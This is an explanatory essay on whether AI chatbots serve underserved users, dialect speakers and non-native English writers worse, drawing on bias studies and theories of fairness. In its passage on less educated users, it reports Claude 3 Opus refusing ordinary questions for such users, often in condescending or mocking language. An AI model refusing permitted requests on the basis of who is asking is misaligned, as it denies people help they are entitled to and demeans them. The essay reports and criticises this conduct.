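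Developers may also mistake continued use for satisfaction when badly served customers have no choice but to stay. If those customers left, the company could at least see that something was wrong. Surveys may not reveal the problem either. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but that figure doesn't account for mistakes they hadn't noticed.

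## The argument from underserved populations

A flawed chatbot does the most harm to people like Dana, who have nobody else to ask. Their situation suggests a related argument that starts from access to services instead of race:

1. People who can't easily reach a doctor, lawyer or tutor have the most to gain from cheap advice.
2. Some of them turn to chatbots for that reason.
3. Chatbots serve many of them worse than they serve other people.
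4. A chatbot's average performance therefore overstates how much it helps the people who need it most.
5. So developers should measure how well chatbots serve these people, and improve that first.

The last line says what developers should do, which facts alone can't establish, so the argument also needs a principle of fairness.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, come closest to making the whole argument. They warn that the people who may rely on LLMs the most will get "subpar, false, or even harmful information". In Word In Black's *Is AI Failing Black Americans in Healthcare?* (2026), the health technology entrepreneur Kamal Grewal similarly argues that, in mental health, the people with the worst care are also the most exposed to AI "that isn't built to help them". The article supports this with Hofmann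 and colleagues' finding that models are prejudiced against people who write AAE, but that finding doesn't show that models give those people worse advice.

### Cheap advice where help is scarce

Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues argue in *Using large language models to promote health equity* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025) that LLMs could help people who can't afford a doctor or easily reach one. They note that an LLM can answer a patient's own question in plain language, while a search engine can only direct her to existing pages. They also argue that researchers have neglected such benefits. In a sample of research on language models, they classified 33 papers as being about equity, of which 28 concentrated on harms and only five on opportunities.

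Pierson and colleagues, who make the hopeful version of the argument, also want developers to test medical chatbots on real questions from underserved patients, but they put more weight on building tools for those patients from the start. They expect market incentives for such tools to be too weak, so they want governments to support the tools through research grants and purchasing.

Cheap advice helps most when a person's main obstacle is a lack of information. A chatbot that explains how to use an inhaler may give a mother much of the help a nurse would. But if it correctly tells her that her son needs a specialist, she still has to find one and pay the bill.

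Some people use chatbots because they can't get help elsewhere, though KFF found that far more users cite speed than cost. OpenAI promotes this use. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company described ChatGPT as "an important ally" in January 2026, as extra federal subsidies for health insurance expired. OpenAI's survey found that three in five Americans had recently used AI for health questions, nearly twice the share KFF found. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* cautions that OpenAI's report on the subject can count as marketing.

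A flawed chatbot is often better than no help, as defenders of chatbots may reply, but not when a mistake does much more harm than a right answer does good. People also usually have other places to turn. Dana could use a search engine or ask a pharmacist, and US law requires nearly every emergency room to examine anyone who comes in, whether or not they can pay. If a chatbot wrongly tells her that her son's breathing is fine, she may not take him there. Even when a chatbot is better than the alternatives, its mistakes are still worth fixing.

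Critics of chatbots may object that the underlying problem is a lack of affordable services, and that better chatbots give governments an excuse not to provide them. Pierson and colleagues share some of this concern, and say that LLMs should supplement efforts to improve access to care, not displace them. The objection doesn't count against a developer making its model better at understanding AAE, because that takes no money from clinics. It has more force against a health system with a fixed budget that buys a chatbot instead of hiring a nurse. The patients who most needed the nurse would then also bear the risk of the chatbot's mistakes. Galatzan's *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI* examines how institutions should share that risk.

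### Less educated and non-native users

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether models give worse answers to people who have little education, speak weak English or live outside the United States. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography. The questions were the 817 in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The biographies included one of Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD, and one of Alexei, from a small Russian village with "not much school there".

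On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the user's education and country but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows how many SciQ questions each model got right.

| User described in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
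| Highly educated American | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Less educated American | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by about four points for the less educated American and one point for the highly educated Iranian, but by 26 points for the less educated Iranian. Being less educated and being Iranian together lowered its accuracy far more than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did badly with every biography, including that of the highly educated American, so education can't be the main cause of its drop. The biographies may have lowered its accuracy just by adding irrelevant text.

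Claude's accuracy fell partly because it refused to answer some questions. Across both tests, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It wouldn't tell a man from a Russian village when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers read the refusals to less educated users and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in about 44% of them. Some of these refusals imitated broken English.

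The experiment has important limits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography, though chatbots that remember earlier conversations may build up something similar, so the setup isn't entirely artificial. They also acknowledge that their LLM-written biographies may exaggerate the effect. In one, a less educated Texan named Jimmy says that his "talkin' ain't always proper", which mixes education with dialect. The study didn't vary race. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the newest models they tested date from early 2024.

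Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026, but Zhang and colleagues ran a similar one with newer open models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 points depending on which of 18 identities the user stated. Across the three models they tested, education affected factual accuracy most. They also trained a simple program to tell from Llama's activations whether an answer was true, and it was right 86% to 87% of the time whatever the user's identity. The model had therefore encoded the facts equally well for everyone but did not always use them in its answers. Claude's refusals fit the same explanation, since it gave other users the answers it withheld from Alexei.

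### Requests in less fluent English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how the wording of a request affects the reply. They took requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, had an LLM translate them into English at different levels of skill, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. One LLM rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, spelling and how fully it developed its ideas, and another rated the replies out of five.

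A one-step increase in a single quality was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so moving three steps, from the lowest level to the highest, would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a vague request gives any helper less information. Grammar mattered less than content or spelling, and among requests with very similar meanings, better grammar went with worse replies. That is mildly reassuring for AAE speakers, though the study didn't include AAE. The scores are also uncertain, because the LLM's ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

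The researchers looked only at the first reply. A user who gets a poor one can explain again and may end up with an equally good answer, but the researchers count the extra messages as a burden in themselves.

These effects may be specific to LLMs or may reproduce how people respond to each other. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared LLMs with clinicians on patient descriptions that differed in gender or language style but not in medical content. The LLMs changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. A patient who uses an LLM because she can't reach a clinician may therefore get advice that depends more on how she writes.

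The best counter-evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), which gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 433 engineering questions in English and Persian. The difference in accuracy ranged from 0.2 points in favor of Persian to 2.5 points in favor of English, with no significant difference overall. Many individual answers changed with the language, but the gains and losses roughly canceled out. If leading models do almost as well in Persian as in English, they should be able to handle a change of dialect. But a worried parent's message may lack the careful wording and complete details of an exam question. Models also do worse in some other languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese than in English.

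Writing in SAE doesn't always avoid the problem, despite the common objection that users could switch to it. The models did worse on the questions that followed Alexei's biography even though those questions were in standard English. Switching also takes work that SAE speakers don't have to do, and someone still learning English may be unable to do it. A developer can spare users that work by improving the model's instructions or having software translate messages first.

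### What an average conceals

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about their health have a doctor, and that the chatbot is right 90% of the time for them but 75% of the time for the ten who don't. Its average accuracy is 88.5%. By the break-even condition, asking is worthwhile at that accuracy as long as a mistake does less than 7.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For people without a doctor, the limit is three times. If a mistake does five times as much harm, the chatbot looks worthwhile on average but leaves the people who depend on it most worse off than if they had no answer.

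The argument works only if the people who get worse answers also lack other help. These groups can differ, since a well-insured professor may write in her third language and an uninsured man may write perfect Standard American English. No published study seems to compare chatbots' accuracy for real users with and without a regular doctor.

The closest evidence comes from a test of ChatGPT Health by researchers at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system. According to TechBriefly (2026), they found no statistically detectable effect of a patient's race, gender or barriers to care on how urgently the chatbot told the patient to seek help. The study couldn't rule out medically important differences, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbots serve underserved people worse simply because of who they are. Any gap probably comes more from how people write and what they leave out.

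### When a better model widens the gap

A new model can be more accurate for everyone and still widen the gap between language varieties. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, accuracy rose from 67.8% with GPT-4 to 83.2% with GPT-4o in SAE, and from 61.2% to 71.6% in AAE, but the gap grew from about seven points to nearly 12. Whether this was progress depends on whether fairness requires a smaller gap or only better results in both varieties.

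If fairness means equal performance, GPT-4o was a step backwards. In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026) wants medical AI to raise the standard of care for everyone without widening the existing gap, and GPT-4o would meet only the first condition. But a developer could also equalize performance by giving SAE speakers worse answers, which would help nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the leveling-down objection to equality. Supporters of equality can reply that it is one value among several, so they can regard the wider gap as a loss and still prefer GPT-4o.

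Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same. For chatbots, this suggests a minimum standard of accuracy for every group. If the minimum were 70%, GPT-4o would meet it, because it brought both varieties above that level. If it were 80%, GPT-4o would fall short for AAE speakers. A minimum suits safety especially well. For example, a developer could withhold a medical chatbot until it reliably recognizes emergencies in every major dialect. But once every group is above the minimum, this principle gives no reason to object to a gap between them, however large.

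Parfit explored the view, usually called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, GPT-4o was clearly progress, since both groups gained. The view also gives no reason to level down, because doing so benefits no one.

John Rawls proposed a stricter rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a chatbot is a stretch. If we apply it anyway, GPT-4o is better than GPT-4, but OpenAI probably could have done more for the worst-off users, because telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut the gap by more than half.

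Prioritarianism and the difference principle can lead to different conclusions about what a developer should do first. Suppose AAE speakers are the least advantaged users and write 100 of every 1,000 questions, and the developer can make only one of two updates.

| | Extra right answers in SAE | Extra right answers in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| General update | 90 | 4 |
| Dialect update | 9 | 9 |

The difference principle favors the dialect update because it does more for AAE speakers. A prioritarian would choose it over the alternative, which gives AAE speakers five fewer right answers but SAE speakers 81 more, only if a right answer for an AAE speaker counted more than 16 times as much. The moral weight needed is smaller if AAE speakers have fewer alternatives and so benefit more from each right answer. If a right answer did them four times as much good, that good would need to count only about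 four times as much.

The argument that developers should improve performance for underserved users first therefore needs a strong principle or a large benefit. The weaker conclusion that developers should measure the gap and fix what they can with few resources follows from all four principles, as long as some group is below the minimum.

### The inverse care law

In 1971, Julian Tudor Hart, a Welsh general practitioner in a mining village, described what he called the inverse care law in The Lancet. He wrote that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most, and that market forces make this worse. Sicker, poorer areas had overworked doctors and worse facilities, he argued.

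Amirfar, who works at a Brooklyn hospital that serves many low-income patients, sees a similar pattern in medical technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Black patients, patients who didn't speak English and patients from poorer areas were less likely to complete video or phone appointments. Small hospitals also adopted electronic health records much later than large ones. Amirfar expects the same pattern with AI, where the quality of a patient's care may depend on which model version her hospital can afford.

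Hart's law only partly fits chatbots. Dana can open one as easily as a wealthy person can, and KFF found that uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to ask AI about mental health. Underserved people were among the last to benefit from video appointments, but they are not the last to use chatbots. The law may still apply to quality, if a chatbot that is available to everyone works worse for those who need it most. Paid versions could also bring back the older pattern, in which people with more money get a better service.

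Hart's point about markets does apply here. A company earns little from users who don't pay, so it has little commercial reason to fix mistakes that mainly affect them. This is why Pierson and colleagues call for public funding. One precedent is the $27 billion federal program for electronic health records, which Amirfar wants to imitate. It raised the yearly growth in hospitals' adoption of these records from 3.2% to 14.2%.

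### Who counts as underserved

The argument works poorly when applied to race. Asian adults use chatbots more than any other group in the surveys that report on them separately, but they are not the usual example of an underserved population, because on average they have higher incomes than White adults and are more likely to have degrees. Developers who chose which racial groups to help by how much each uses chatbots would start with Asian Americans, but they might leave them out if they chose by average income.

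Neither choice makes sense, because the group average hides large differences within the group. A software engineer from a wealthy suburb and a restaurant worker who speaks little English may both count as Asian. The research on translated Chinese requests suggests that the restaurant worker could get worse replies, and he may also have no regular doctor. This argument gives him a strong claim and the engineer almost none.

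The same is true within other groups. A Black lawyer who writes to chatbots in SAE and has a good doctor is not underserved, while a White man in rural Texas who lives two hours from a clinic may be. Jimmy's biography made some models less accurate. People without a phone or an internet connection may be the most underserved, but a better chatbot would not help them.

The principles also support different people's claims. Under equal performance, the Black lawyer has a complaint if a chatbot misinterprets what she writes in AAE, however successful she is. Prioritarianism and the difference principle give more weight to the uninsured Texan because they are based on how well people's lives are going overall.

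### Better service without guessing who the user is

A developer who knows that its model is worse in AAE could warn AAE speakers not to rely on it. But a warning aimed at one group is paternalistic if it steers adults away from a tool that may still be their best option, and they may take it to mean the product isn't for them. Claude's refusals to less educated users were an extreme version of this. In one, it declined to answer a technical question because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences".

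People still need to know about serious risks before they can decide for themselves. Without restricting anyone's access, a developer could publish its chatbot's results for each dialect and warn all users about the tasks on which it is unreliable, such as deciding whether symptoms are an emergency.

A chatbot could also try to infer each user's race and adjust its answers. Models already seem to respond to clues about who is writing. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations by 1,396 people before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. They wrote the questions so that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking, but Llama 3's answers still differed significantly between Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. Both models they tested also recommended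 lower salaries to non-White users.

The medical result may overstate the problem, because the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain. Different groups may also have talked about different things in the earlier conversations, so dialect may not be the cause. The differences also didn't always amount to clearly worse service. Across the medical questions, Black users were more likely than White users to be advised to seek care. That advice could save the life of someone having an emergency, but it could also send an uninsured person to an expensive, unnecessary visit.

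Deliberate tailoring by race would make such differences harder to detect and justify. Guesses about a user's race would often be wrong, since many Black Americans write in SAE and some AAE speakers aren't Black. Tailoring would also create a record of people's race that they never agreed to share. And it could bring in stereotypes. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which LLMs associated different English dialects with different stereotypes.

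A chatbot can understand dialect without any of this. To interpret "my chest be hurting" correctly, it has to have learned what habitual *be* means, but it doesn't have to identify who typed the sentence. Zhang and colleagues' method applies a similar idea to identities that users state. It writes the answer without irrelevant personal details, then adjusts only the presentation if the developer wants. A final check discards the adjusted version if its meaning has changed. Developers need to know people's dialects to measure the gap, but they can ask paid volunteers instead of guessing about their customers.

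### Who has to test

US rules on AI in health care deal with bias more than with dialect. *Health Equity in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes eight major regulations and guidelines that affect LLMs in US health care, and treats linguistic and cultural bias as one of three main areas of concern. One federal rule, issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patient care. This requirement, which was due to take effect in May 2025, applies to tools that use race, sex, age, disability or national origin as an input. The rule doesn't mention dialect, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that someone uses at home.

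Amirfar goes further and proposes that, before using a tool, hospitals require vendors to prove that it performs comparably across race or ethnicity, language and insurance status. Hospitals have no legal duty to do this. The requirement would catch some problems, but a tool could perform comparably in English and Spanish and still misread AAE.

The leading developers don't appear to publish their models' accuracy by dialect. University researchers run most of the published tests, and they often finish after the developer has replaced the model. Commenting on the Mount Sinai study in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, argues that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

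One test isn't enough, because models keep changing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how much more money models would invest when a person had an elite education. For Claude Fable 5.1, the effect size was 0.71 in September 2026 and 0.88 five weeks later. The researchers repeated each test only once, so they can't say how much of the change was due to chance. But a developer that tested for dialect differences only at launch would also have difficulty knowing whether the result still held.

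A useful duty would therefore require developers to repeat the tests with each new version, including the free one. They could start with matched requests in SAE, AAE and other common varieties, written by people who speak them, and report the number of errors as well as the gap. They would also need to test open-ended advice, where a chatbot can ask what the user meant, because questions like Dana's about her son's asthma aren't multiple choice.
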